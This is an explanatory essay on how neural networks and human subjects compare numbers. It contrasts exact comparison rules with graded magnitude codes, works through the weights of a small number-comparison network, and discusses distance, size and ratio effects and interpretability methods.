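# Rules or Magnitude Codes: How Neural Networks Compare Numbers, and How to Tell

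## What separates a comparison rule from a magnitude code?

Number comparison is the task of deciding which of two numbers is larger. Psychologists have used it since the 1960s to study how people think about quantity. Researchers have since built artificial neural networks to do the same task, some to model the human mind and others to study the networks themselves. The task is easy to score because every pair of different numbers has one right answer. A network might use a comparison rule, an explicit procedure that gives the exact answer for every pair. It might instead rely on a magnitude code, an internal state that varies gradually with the size of a number, so that close numbers have similar states. Both methods can pass the same test, so a perfect score is little evidence of which one a network uses.

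Neural networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained several kinds of network to receive a run of up to 20 items, produce the same number of responses, and then stop. All of the networks they analysed passed 99% accuracy. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry one state forward, typically kept a single running count that rose during the items and fell during the responses. Small transformers, built on the design behind today's language models, mostly kept no running count and recomputed the total from the whole sequence at every step. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, which Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) adopt in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the two kinds of network match at the computational level (what problem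 they solve) but differ at the algorithmic level (which variables they use, and how).

### What a network is made of

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number, its activity. Connections run between units, and each connection has a weight, a learned number that multiplies the activity passing along it. A receiving unit adds up everything that arrives, usually adds a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a squashing function that confines the result to a fixed range. Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022), in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*, used a common S-shaped one,

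y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any total x into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of 6 gives 0.998, so large totals crowd together near the ceiling.

Suppose two input units hold the numbers 2 and 3, and they connect to one output unit with weights of 1 and −1. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, the output is about 0.27, and we can read any output below 0.5 as "the second number is larger". A person chose the weights in this example, but in a trained network they start out small and random. During training, the network receives example pairs with the right answers, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which Shultz and colleagues measure as the sum of squared differences between actual and correct outputs. Whatever method of comparison the network ends up with is a by-product of reducing this error, so researchers have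 to look for it after training.

Bigger networks arrange their units in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The list of activities in one layer at one step is called an internal state, or hidden state. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model that Hindupur and colleagues studied, each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. Unlike the toy example, a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and in Qwen each digit is a separate token. The model receives forty-seven as a 4 followed by a 7, so if it has any internal measure of size, it must have built that measure from the digits.

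### Four ways to find the larger number

The digit rule, which children learn at school, first compares the lengths of two whole numbers written without leading zeros. The longer number is larger, so 478 is larger than 92. If the lengths match, the rule compares digits from left to right until it reaches a position where they differ, and the number with the larger digit there is larger. For example, 478 is larger than 473 because the first two digits match and 8 is larger than 3. This works because one unit in any position outweighs everything that the positions to its right can contribute (100 is more than 99). The rule needs only the order of the ten digits and doesn't estimate how big either number is or how far apart they are.

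Decimals break the first step, since 9.11 has more digits than 9.9 but is smaller. The repaired rule compares the whole-number parts as before. If they tie, it compares the digits after the point from left to right, treating any missing digit as zero. So 9.9 becomes 9.90, which is larger than 9.11 because its tenths digit is 9 rather than 1. Language models have produced both the repaired rule and the broken one. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) prints the working of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 8.11 and 8.9. The model checks the whole-number parts, pads 8.9 to 8.90, and answers correctly. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints the working of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9.11 and 9.8. That model treats the digits after the point as whole numbers, notes that 11 is greater than 8, and picks 9.11. Yang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Number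 Cookbook* that GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with 9.11 and 9.9.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to the way models split text: 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model then compares "11" with "9". This may well be right for some models, but it can't explain every case, because Qwen2.5-7B splits numbers into single digits and made the same mistake. The mistake has become uncommon. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, a software vendor's poll of AI models, 41 of 48 votes went to 9.9.

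The difference rule subtracts n₂ from n₁ and judges n₁ larger exactly when the result is positive. Shultz and colleagues point out that multiplying the difference by any positive number β doesn't change its sign, so a single unit with incoming weights β and −β can carry out the rule. The rule also works for decimals and negative numbers (9.11 − 9.9 = −0.79, so 9.9 is larger). But the inputs must already be quantities, so a network that receives digits has to convert them first, and the conversion may be the hard part.

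A lookup table stores the answer to each pair separately. This is manageable for the digits 1 to 9, which make 72 ordered pairs of unequal numbers, but two-digit numbers make 8,010 pairs and four-digit numbers about 81 million. A table gives exact answers, but only for the pairs it stores.

With a magnitude code, each number becomes a position on an internal scale, and the comparison consists of finding which position lies further along. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, sets out a leading version for people and animals judging sets of dots. A set of n dots evokes a value that varies from moment to moment around the logarithm of n, with the same amount of scatter for every n. On a logarithmic scale 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2, while 19 and 20 almost coincide. When two numbers sit that close, the scatter will sometimes reverse their order, and the answer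 comes out wrong. (How a set of units might hold such a scale, for instance in a place code or a thermometer code, is a further matter.)

### How people compare digits

This debate started with an experiment in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (Moyer and Landauer, 1967). Educated adults almost never make mistakes when choosing the larger of two digits, and Moyer and Landauer asked how they do it. They considered that people might judge digits the way they judge physical stimuli, remember an inequality sign for each pair, or do some digital computation such as counting the space between the two values.

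Moyer and Landauer had students choose the larger of two digits as quickly and accurately as possible. Responses were slower, and errors slightly more common, when the digits were close together. A plain lookup table doesn't explain this, because fetching the entry for 5 and 6 should take no longer than fetching the entry for 1 and 9. They concluded that people convert the numerals to "analogue magnitudes" and compare those much as they would compare the loudness of two sounds or the length of two lines. *A Computational Model of Number Comparison* (Zorzi and Butterworth, 1999) adds that the best predictor of digit comparison times was an equation already used for judgments of physical magnitude, though it accounts for only about half of the variance.

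Three regularities come up constantly in this literature.

- The distance effect: comparison is slower or less accurate when the two numbers are closer together. People find 4 and 5 harder than 1 and 9.
- The size effect: at a fixed distance, comparison is slower or less accurate for larger numbers. *Cognitive control in number processing* gives the example of 517 and 519, which are harder than 17 and 19.
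- The ratio effect: performance depends on the ratio of the two numbers. Pairs whose ratio is near one, such as 8 and 9, are harder than pairs such as 2 and 3.

Weber's law predicts the ratio effect. The law holds that the smallest difference a person can detect grows in proportion to the magnitudes involved. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 12 can only just tell 100 from about 120. If only the ratio matters, the other two effects follow. Widening the gap while keeping the smaller number fixed moves the ratio away from one, and increasing both numbers by the same amount moves it towards one.

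A distance effect can come from an exact procedure as well as from a magnitude code. Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976), in *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, describe a model by the psychologist John Parkman in which an internal counter runs until it reaches the smaller digit, and the person then picks the other one. The counting is exact, and its duration depends only on the smaller digit. Among the digits 1 to 9, the smaller digit is on average 4.5 for pairs one apart, 4 for pairs two apart and 3.5 for pairs three apart, so wider pairs get faster answers on average. Banks and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that people count like this, partly because people don't take longer to name larger digits and some effect of distance remains after allowing for the smaller digit. Still, the model shows that a distance effect alone is not enough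 evidence for a magnitude code.

The digit rule has a similar property if its steps happen one after another, because comparing 473 with 478 takes more steps than comparing 478 with 92. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) briefly reviews the human evidence on multi-digit numbers, which is mixed. Some experiments found that response times jump at the boundaries between decades, or that people process tens and units separately. One found signs that people both process the digits separately and judge the number as a whole.

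### Graded content and exact procedure

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two questions. The first is whether the stored quantity is discrete or graded, meaning that it changes gradually from one number to the next. The second is whether the procedure that acts on this quantity gives the exact answer every time or only usually. "Rule" suggests discrete and exact, and "magnitude" suggests graded and approximate, but the two answers can vary independently.

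A network could store each number as its natural logarithm, so that 473 becomes about 6.159 and 478 about 6.170. This is a thoroughly graded code, in which close numbers have nearly identical states. Applying the difference rule to the stored values gives 0.0105, which is positive, so 478 is larger. The same test works for every pair of positive numbers because the logarithm always rises with its input. Errors come from noise or limited precision, not from the compression itself. If a random disturbance of typical size 0.1 is added to each stored value, the network compares 473 and 478 little better than chance. It still compares 3 and 8 reliably, because their logarithms differ by 0.98, although they are also five apart. Distance, size and ratio effects all appear even though the network is still using the same rule.

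Something close to the noiseless case seems to occur in a real language model. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers, mostly with two digits each. They found that the model represents each number's magnitude as a position along a direction in its internal state, and brings the two magnitudes together at the second number's place in the text. Some units then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later units combine those results into a signal that almost perfectly tracks whether the first number is larger. The model therefore uses graded magnitudes as inputs to a nearly exact comparison, so neither "magnitude" nor "rule" fully describes it.

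The reverse combination is just as possible. A network could store every digit precisely but use only the leading ones, which often predict the right answer, as with 478 and 921, but can't separate 473 from 478. Discrete content can even produce graded performance. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, defend an account of human comparison in which each digit is a separate node in a network of concepts. On this account, the size effect could come from how often people meet each digit, and the distance effect from how strongly each digit is associated with "small" or "large".

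Dehaene draws a related distinction between what a code represents and how it represents it. A brain that encodes n as log n still represents n, just as a computer working in binary still adds one and one to make two. A logarithmic code therefore doesn't rule out exact arithmetic, as long as the operations suit the code.

### What "symbolic" can mean

People often frame the dispute as whether a network is "symbolic", a word that can refer to at least three different standards. A network can meet one of them while failing another.

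The most lenient criterion for a comparison rule concerns exact behaviour. Shultz and colleagues write that their trained network "looks as if it is operating at a symbolic level", apart from a very few errors. This claim is about the network's answers, and it is only as strong as the range of pairs tested. A complete lookup table for the digits 1 to 9 would also meet the criterion on those digits.

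A stricter standard requires discrete variables that can be swapped. Grant and colleagues define a symbolic algorithm as one whose rules operate on distinct variables, each with a definite type and a value that can change, like the variables in a computer program. To test for such a variable, researchers can run a network once on three items and once on eight, then take the part of its internal state that seems to hold the count in the second run and copy it into the first. If the network then produces eight responses instead of three, that part of the state is working as a variable.

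The strictest standard requires a variable to work equally well whatever number it holds. In a computer program, swapping in a 17 works as well as swapping in a 2. If a network's swaps sometimes fail, they should fail equally often for all numbers. Grant and colleagues found that swaps in their recurrent networks became gradually less reliable as the counts grew larger and as the new count moved further from the old one. They therefore call the variables "graded" or "symbol-like", because they mostly worked as variables but still showed signs of a continuous scale. They also note that larger counts were rarer in training, which may explain part of the pattern.

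The digit rule on paper meets all three standards. The noiseless logarithmic network meets the first, and whether it is symbolic in any further sense depends on whether we require discreteness for its own sake. It seems better to say which standard we are using than to argue over the word "symbolic".

### Where the accounts come apart

The distinction between these accounts matters because they predict different results on inputs that nobody has tested yet. A lookup table should do no better than guessing on a new pair. The digit rule for whole numbers should handle new whole numbers of any length but fail on decimals, including decimals that are far apart. For example, it would put 1.11 above 1.9. The difference rule should carry over to decimals and negative numbers if the network gets the quantities right. A noisy magnitude code should do well on any numbers it can place on its scale,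 but get worse as their ratio approaches one.

Some failures look like the last of these. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a model that compares three-digit numerals after 8,192 examples. Its accuracy is 0.97 when one number is half the other and falls to 0.68 when they differ by a fifteenth. Accuracy would not decline if the model used an exact digit rule. It might decline under a faulty one, because close numbers tend to share their leading digits, and a network that is unreliable past the first digit would do badly on those pairs. Pairs in which closeness and shared digits conflict can distinguish a magnitude code from a faulty digit rule. A network with a magnitude code should be less accurate on 499 and 501 than on 410 and 490, while one with the faulty digit rule should be more accurate.

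The errors can also differ. An error in a magnitude code should land near the true value, so that the network treats 478 as 471, while an error in a code that stores each digit separately could turn 478 into 978. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations*, observe that language models' numerical errors often scatter across the digits of the answer rather than cluster around its value.

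A model can also fail on formats that a test left out. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that language models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When the question mixed notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Two of them almost always named whichever number came second. GPT-4.1, a larger model that is now fairly old, reached 94%. Anyone who had tested the smaller models only on ordinary numerals would have seen a perfect score and could easily have credited them with a general rule for comparing numbers.

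## Can a small network's weights show that it has learned a rule?

Perfect scores on familiar numerals are weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule, so a natural next step is to examine its weights. Shultz and colleagues built a network small enough that every weight can be examined. It has one input unit for the left number and one for the right, and the activity of each unit is the number itself. A third unit, the bias, always has an activity of 1. These three units connect directly to two output units, one for "left is larger" and one for "right is larger", so the network has six weights and no hidden units.

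### Training and results

The training set was the 72 ordered pairs of different digits from 1 to 9. The conference version of the work, *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Robust Generalization* (Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang, 2023), gives the targets as 1 for the output on the side of the larger number and 0 for the other. The learning algorithm, cascade-correlation, starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time if a task requires them. This task never required any. Each simulation used 20 networks with different random starting weights. On average, they learned the task in 9.65 passes through the pairs.

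A network like this takes the same time to process every pair, so on its own it can't model response times. Shultz and colleagues therefore added a decision stage, with one decision unit for each output. Each decision unit starts at 0 and gains a tenth of its output's activity on every cycle. The cycling stops when the two units differ by 0.9, and the number of cycles represents the response time. If one output is at 1 and the other at 0, the gap grows by 0.1 per cycle and the decision takes 9 cycles. With outputs of 0.7 and 0.5, the gap grows by only 0.02 per cycle and the decision takes 45.

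The networks showed both a distance effect and a ratio effect. Error fell as the digits got further apart and was almost zero at distances of 6 to 8, and the number of cycles fell similarly. In a second simulation, error and cycles both rose as the ratio of the smaller digit to the larger approached one. "Error" here means the squared gap between the outputs and their targets, so a network can have a large error on 8 and 9 and still choose 9. This measure is closer to a lack of confidence than to the errors Moyer and Landauer's students made, which were choices of the wrong digit.

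Shultz and colleagues then tested the networks on numbers they had never met.

| Test | Mean proportion correct | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers | .97 | .04 |
| Three-digit numbers | .96 | .02 |
| Four-digit numbers | .93 | .08 |
| Negative numbers, −1 to −9 | .90 | .07 |
| Decimals, 1.5 to 9.5 | .9993 | .003 |

The first three tests used 20 randomly drawn pairs each, and the last two used 72 pairs each. The score for decimals amounts to one wrong answer in 1,440. But these decimals were 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5. Nearly all of them lay within the range of the training digits, and no two were less than 1 apart, so the test included no pairs like 9.11 and 9.9.

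### Why the weights should be opposite

To explain these scores, Shultz and colleagues derive what they call a logical model. Suppose an output unit receives the left number n₁ through a weight w₁, the right number n₂ through a weight w₂, and a constant c from the bias. Its total is

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + c.

For an exact comparison, this total should be positive when n₁ is larger, negative when n₂ is larger, and zero when they are equal. When both numbers equal n, this requires (w₁ + w₂)n + c = 0, which holds for every n only if c is zero and the two weights sum to zero. If the first weight is β, the total is then β(n₁ − n₂), which is the difference rule. The right output uses the reverse difference with its own weight α, giving α(n₂ − n₁).

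This predicts that the two number weights entering each output should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Shultz and colleagues checked this in 20 trained networks by plotting the weight from the opposite side's number against the weight from the same side's number. Same-side weights were positive and opposite-side weights were negative. Straight lines accounted for nearly all the variation in the weights' sizes, and the researchers consider the prediction confirmed.

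A good straight-line fit does not show that the weights cancel. If the negative weight were always 87% of the size of the positive one, the line would fit perfectly, but no pair of weights would sum to zero. The 2022 paper describes the points as lying along the line on which the two sizes are equal, while the conference version refers only to the estimated line. A claim that a network has learned a rule depends on how close its own weights come to cancelling.

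The training data may also be enough to explain the weights. The training set contains every pair in both orders, so swapping the two numbers and flipping the answers leaves it unchanged. If a single setting of weights fits these data best, it must have the same symmetry, which means equal and opposite weights and no bias. Any method that fits a weighted sum to these data, including ordinary statistical regression, should approach that setting. The weights are therefore good evidence that the network computes a difference, but much weaker evidence that it has discovered something about numbers, because any linear readout of a difference requires opposite weights.

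### A worked example

Shultz and colleagues print the weights of one representative network. Its left output receives the left number with a weight of 1.4 and the right number with a weight of −1.22. Its right output receives the right number with a weight of 0.97 and the left number with a weight of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, set both bias weights to zero (a trained network's biases will usually differ from zero). For a left number L and a right number R, the totals are

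left output: 1.4L − 1.22R

right output: 0.97R − L

The squashing function keeps totals in the same order, so the left output wins when 1.4L − 1.22R is greater than 0.97R − L, which simplifies to

2.40L > 2.19R.

An exact comparison would need to weight both numbers equally. Since 2.40 divided by 2.19 is about 1.096, this network chooses the number on the right only when it is more than about 9.6% larger than the one on the left.

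| Left and right numbers | Left total | Right total | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 9, correct |
| 9 and 8 | 2.84 | −1.24 | 9, correct |
| 98 and 99 | 16.42 | −1.97 | 98, wrong |
| 99 and 98 | 19.04 | −3.94 | 99, correct |
| 9.11 and 9.9 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 9.11, wrong |

The network gets all 72 digit pairs right, because even the closest pair by ratio, 8 and 9, differs by 12.5%. Among the 8,010 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, it gets 384 wrong and ties on one, 73 and 80, for an accuracy of about 95%, close to the reported average of .97. With three-digit numbers it gets about 5.3% wrong, and that rate hardly changes for longer numbers, because only the ratio matters.

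Random pairs make this network look better than it is, since the two numbers are usually far apart. When the numbers are consecutive and the larger is on the right, the network gets 88 of the 89 two-digit pairs wrong, from 10 and 11 up to 98 and 99. Much larger networks can have the same weakness. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of random integers. Some had perfect measured accuracy but could not sort a list of consecutive integers, which almost never turns up at random.

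The example network errs only when the ratio of the two numbers is close to one, as a magnitude code would, but its errors all occur with the numbers in one order. It always gets 98 and 99 wrong and always gets 99 and 98 right, whereas a noisy magnitude code would sometimes fail on each. The decision stage also separates the two accounts, because a system that could barely tell 98 from 99 should be slow to choose between them. The network takes 75 cycles to reach the correct answer for 8 and 9, where the outputs are 0.55 and 0.67, but only 11 to reach the wrong answer for 98 and 99, where they are almost 1 and 0.12.

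Averaging across networks can hide this mismatch. If other networks in a group of 20 have the opposite mismatch, some will fail on 98 and 99 and others on 99 and 98. The group average could then show errors in both orders that become gradually more common as the ratio approaches one, like a noisy magnitude code, although no single network behaves that way. Reporting each network's errors separately, with both orders of every pair, would be better.

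### How closely the weights have to match

With zero biases, a network gets all 72 digit pairs right if the two numbers in the inequality (2.40 and 2.19 in the example) are within 12.5% of each other. Getting all two-digit pairs right requires a match within about 1%, and getting all four-digit pairs right requires one within about 0.01%, so each extra digit requires a match roughly ten times closer. A network trained on single digits can therefore get every training example right with weights that cancel too roughly for longer numbers.

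Biases loosen the constraint further and probably explain the low score on negative numbers. With zero biases, changing the sign of both inputs changes the sign of both totals, which correctly reverses the choice. A network that got all the positive digits right would then get all the negative ones right too. The average on negative numbers was .90, so biases must have mattered.

Suppose a network chooses the left number whenever 1.2L − R − 1 is positive. The weights differ in size by 20%, but the constant compensates across the training range, and the network gets all 72 digit pairs right. For −1 and −2 the result is −0.2, so it wrongly chooses −2. It makes the same mistake on every pair of neighbouring negatives with the larger one on the left. In total, it gets 10 of the 72 negative pairs wrong and ties on another. The network has fitted a line that is close to the correct one between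 1 and 9 but moves away from it outside that range. The decimals were easy because they lay where the fit was good.

### Where the order of the numbers came from

An exact comparison rule depends on the order of the numbers, such as 7 coming between 6 and 8. This network did not have to learn that order, because the input unit's activity is the magnitude, so an activity of 7 lies between activities of 6 and 8 before any training.

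Shultz and colleagues see it differently. They describe the network as initially ignorant of the relative sizes of its inputs, and they show one network that began with none of the 72 pairs correct and another that began with half. It is true that an untrained network doesn't connect larger activity with the right output. But if "correct" means that the right output was the more active one, a network with every pair wrong already has the digits in perfect order, only reversed. Independent guesses would get all 72 wrong about once in 2⁷² attempts. (The word may instead mean that the outputs came close enough to their targets, in which case a score of zero is less informative.)

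With zero biases, two examples are enough to train this network. Any weights that give the right answer for (8, 9) and (9, 8) also give the right answer for the other 70 digit pairs. *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans* (Phillips, 1998) had already made the general point that if a single real number represents each item, a linear system with one variable can generalise without limit from two examples. Phillips therefore gave his own networks a separate unit for each item, as a control.

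Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, reaches a similar conclusion about networks that devote one unit to each variable, using as his example an earlier model by Shultz of how children judge a balance beam. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a linear activation function can only compute functions such as f(x) = x or f(x) = 2x, which apply to every number, and learning only selects one of them. Marcus's argument concerns functions that give a different output for every input. Comparison isn't such a function, but his reasoning about inputs still applies. Once a comparison network has a suitable weighted difference, it applies that difference to 4,730 just as it does to 4.

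Shultz and colleagues offer two explanations of the strong generalisation. The first is that the straight line where the two numbers are equal separates the correct answers, and larger numbers lie further along that line. This seems right, as long as the learned line is close enough to the true one. The second, that the network has learned the basics of the Arabic number system, is hard to accept because the network never receives digits or their places. It receives 473 as an activity of 473, so the result would be the same if the experimenters had written the number in Roman numerals.

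A simple control would show how much the input contributes by assigning the nine activities to the digits in a scrambled order, so that 1 might become 7 and 2 might become 3. No setting of the six weights could then get all 72 pairs right, because a weighted sum can follow only an order that the activities already have. Cascade-correlation would have to add hidden units, and the network would have to learn the order itself.

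### Symbols and digit strings

Shultz and colleagues defend numeric inputs partly on the grounds that psychologists use them in experiments on number comparison. But participants in those experiments see numerals, and the shape of a 7 isn't larger than the shape of a 6. A fairer model would have a separate input unit for each digit on each side, 18 in all, with one unit active on the left and one on the right.

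If the digit 7 is left out of training, the network has no basis for ranking it when it later appears. Marcus explains that the usual learning procedures multiply each weight change by the activity of the input unit, so a unit that is always off keeps its initial random weights. Digits that appear in training can acquire an order through their weights, but a two-digit number would need a new unit, with weights that no example has changed. A score of .97 on two-digit numbers would therefore be very surprising in such a network, while in the network with numeric inputs it mostly measures how nearly the weights cancel.

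*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* proves a related limit for tasks that depend on whether two items are identical. Under some encodings, a broad class of learning methods, including standard deep networks, cannot make the correct inference about new items. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) explains that the learner may be unable to tell apart two symbols that never appeared in training, whereas people can see at once that two unfamiliar letters differ. These results concern identity rather than order, but they support the same conclusion, that generalisation scores mean little until we know how the input was encoded.

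Digit strings lie between the two. Training on digits 0 to 9 in every position covers all the symbols in a new four-digit number, but the network still has to learn the order of the digits and that the leftmost difference decides the comparison. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with 10.63 million parameters to compare four-digit numbers in this form. A person following the digit rule moves to the next digit only after a tie. The transformers did not learn the comparisons in that sequence and seemed to learn those at different positions in parallel.

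The separate skills also interfered with each other. While the transformers were learning to output an equals sign for identical numbers, they temporarily got worse at comparing pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, apparently because they treated three matching digits as a sign of equality. In sorting tasks, similar networks sometimes combined the first digits of one number with the last digits of another, producing a number that wasn't in the list. A network with one unit per number can't make that mistake, because it doesn't have to process numbers digit by digit.

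### The authors' case for a near-rule

Shultz and colleagues make a fairly modest claim about rules, and none of this refutes it. They offer the network as a simple example of how a neural system could implement a rule, and the logical model as a proof of why it works. They don't claim that the implementation is exact, and they regard its inexactness as a virtue. They argue that a purely symbolic system would explain flawless performance but would have trouble explaining the rare errors and the distance and ratio effects that people show. They add that the network's error rates are close to those of adults comparing single digits.

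A network can show a distance effect even if it follows a difference rule perfectly. With exactly opposite weights of 1 and −1 and the same squashing function and decision stage, the logical model takes 20 cycles for digits one apart and 10 cycles for digits eight apart, and it never chooses wrongly. The distance effect therefore can't show whether the learned weights fall short of a perfect difference rule.

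The rare errors come from inexact weights, but they aren't much like human errors. Adults occasionally make mistakes comparing single digits, while the trained networks get every single-digit pair right and fail on larger numbers. The network in the worked example also fails on the same pairs every time. Similar overall error rates on such different tasks are weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

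The network is small enough that its weights fully explain its behaviour, and they show that it follows an approximate difference rule. It learned the direction of the comparison and most of the cancellation, while the experimenters supplied the order of the numbers through the input.

### Reading rules from the weights of larger networks

A more demanding case is a network that receives numbers as unrelated symbols. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, where each number has its own symbol. Each transformer has a single attention layer, which determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. The researchers found from the weights that the attention a number receives rises steadily with its size, whatever the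 other numbers are. The network then copies whatever it attends to. Because the symbols start out unrelated, this order comes from training.

The order is also graded, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In a list with three 62s and one 63, the 63 gets only about 53% of the attention. Average accuracy is still 99.92%, so a graded code again supports nearly exact answers.

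Gross and colleagues also measured how much of a network such an interpretation explains by the accuracy they could prove from it. Running the network on all of its nearly 17 million possible inputs proves the full 99.92% but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that divides the network into its main parts and checks each one exhaustively takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3%. A shorter proof, which relies more heavily on the interpretation, takes about 2²¹ and guarantees 70%. The guarantee falls because the interpretation treats some of the weights as noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise does as much harm as possible. In the six-weight network, no weights are left over as noise. With zero biases, the inequality 2.40L > 2.19R identifies every error without running the network.

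Reading one part at a time is also riskier in larger networks. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a theoretical paper, warns against inferring what a transformer does from individual weight matrices. The worked example shows the problem on a small scale. Its left output is above 0.5 for 8 and 9, which on its own would mean that 8 is larger, but the network still answers correctly because the right output is higher.

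Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat experiments by Takehi and colleagues, who had given a language model the printed weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Four of Kundu's networks had learned to play Atari games from the console's memory, and Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found the memory locations with the largest weights, but it relied largely on remembered maps of the games' memory to name Pong and Breakout. It also found the important locations for Ms. Pac-Man, but it had no map that fitted and failed all five times.

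Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, more directly separated finding structure in weights from knowing what it means. He gave the same model, Claude, the weights of a network trained to sort images into ten classes. Claude noticed that the output weights divided the classes into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without changing what the network could do. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual numbering and was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted.

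In number comparison, too, weights of 1 and −1 show that an output computes the difference between two activities, but not what those activities represent. If the experimenters had coded each digit n as 10 − n, the same weights would pick the smaller number.

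## Where in a network can a distance effect come from?

Moyer and Landauer explained the distance effect by proposing that close digits evoke similar magnitudes, which places the effect in the code for each number. But a network that compares numbers also has weights that carry the code to the responses, and a decision stage that takes time to turn the responses' activities into a choice. In some models, the weights or the decision stage produce much of the distance effect.

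### The code

The analogue view, that people compare numbers as noisy values on an internal scale, comes in at least two versions. Zorzi and Butterworth contrast Dehaene's logarithmic scale with one proposed by the psychologists Charles Gallistel and Rochel Gelman, which is evenly spaced but has scatter that grows in proportion to the number. In both versions, performance depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. If r is the larger number divided by the smaller and w is the Weber fraction, the second version gives the chance of a correct answer as

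P = Φ((r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

*The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2016) fitted this formula to the errors of 18 students comparing the digits 1 to 9. A Weber fraction of 0.11 reproduces the students' average error rate of 2.5%. With that value, the formula predicts errors on about 22% of trials comparing 8 and 9, 3% comparing 3 and 4, and almost none comparing 1 and 2.

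The analogue view has a lot going for it. One free number, w, yields both the distance effect and the size effect. The same account covers sets of dots, and it covers infants and animals, who have no numerals at all. It would make sense for numerals, which people invented recently and children learn late, to draw on this older system. Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* describes an experiment by Krajcsi in which people with a larger distance effect for dots also had a larger size effect, which is what a single scale predicts. (For digits, the two effects were unrelated.)

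The analogue view also fits response times for digits well, even in an analysis by its critics. Krajcsi and colleagues found that Moyer and Landauer's equation explained 88% of the variance across digit pairs, against 89% for the better version of their own model. This result somewhat favours the older equation, because they had to choose the form of theirs from several candidates and describe it as speculative.

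Precision is harder for the analogue view to explain. Krajcsi and colleagues ask how such a noisy scale could let people tell 8 from 9 so reliably. They also estimated drift rates, which combine response times and errors into a measure of how quickly evidence builds up towards a decision. On the analogue view, this rate should approach zero as two numbers become indistinguishable, but the estimates for the hardest pairs stayed well above zero. They caution that this result depends on how one defines difficulty and on a simplified estimation method.

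### The decision stage

Zorzi and Butterworth set out to produce both effects without a compressed or noisy code. They used a thermometer code, in which the number n switches on the first n of nine units, so that the code for 7 contains the code for 3. Each of the two numbers has its own nine units, and all 18 connect to two response units, one for each side. The Hebbian learning rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. They trained the network in a single pass through the 72 ordered pairs of different digits, each shown with its correct response.

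The two response units then compete by inhibiting each other. On every cycle, each unit's activity moves a small step towards the level set by its input, with a little random noise. The network responds when the two activities differ by 0.5, and the number of cycles stands for the response time. Zorzi and Butterworth ran every pair 100 times and averaged the results. The distance between the numbers explained 40.3% of the variance in these averages, and the sum of the numbers explained 57.6%. The Welford function, the equation borrowed from judgments of physical magnitude, explained 88.3%. In this function, response time rises with log(L / (L − S)), where L is the larger number and S the smaller.

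Distance and sum are uncorrelated across these pairs, so their shares add up to about 98%. A linear combination of distance and size therefore describes the network better than the Welford function does. The network shows both effects, as people do, but this is weaker evidence that it follows the same law as judgments of physical magnitude.

We can work out where each effect arises. If the wrong response unit is inactive during training, each weight is proportional to the number of training pairs in which its two units were active together. The first unit on the left is on in all 72 pairs, and the correct response is "left" in half of them, so its weights to the two responses are equal. The ninth unit on the left is on only in the 8 pairs where the left number is 9. The left number is always larger in these pairs, so the unit has a weight of 8 to the left response and 0 to the right.

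The total input to each response is the sum of the weights from the active units. For 9 and 1, the totals are 276 for the left response and 156 for the right, a gap of 120. For 9 and 8, they are 360 and 352, a gap of 8. So the distance effect already exists in the inputs to the decision stage, before any competition starts.

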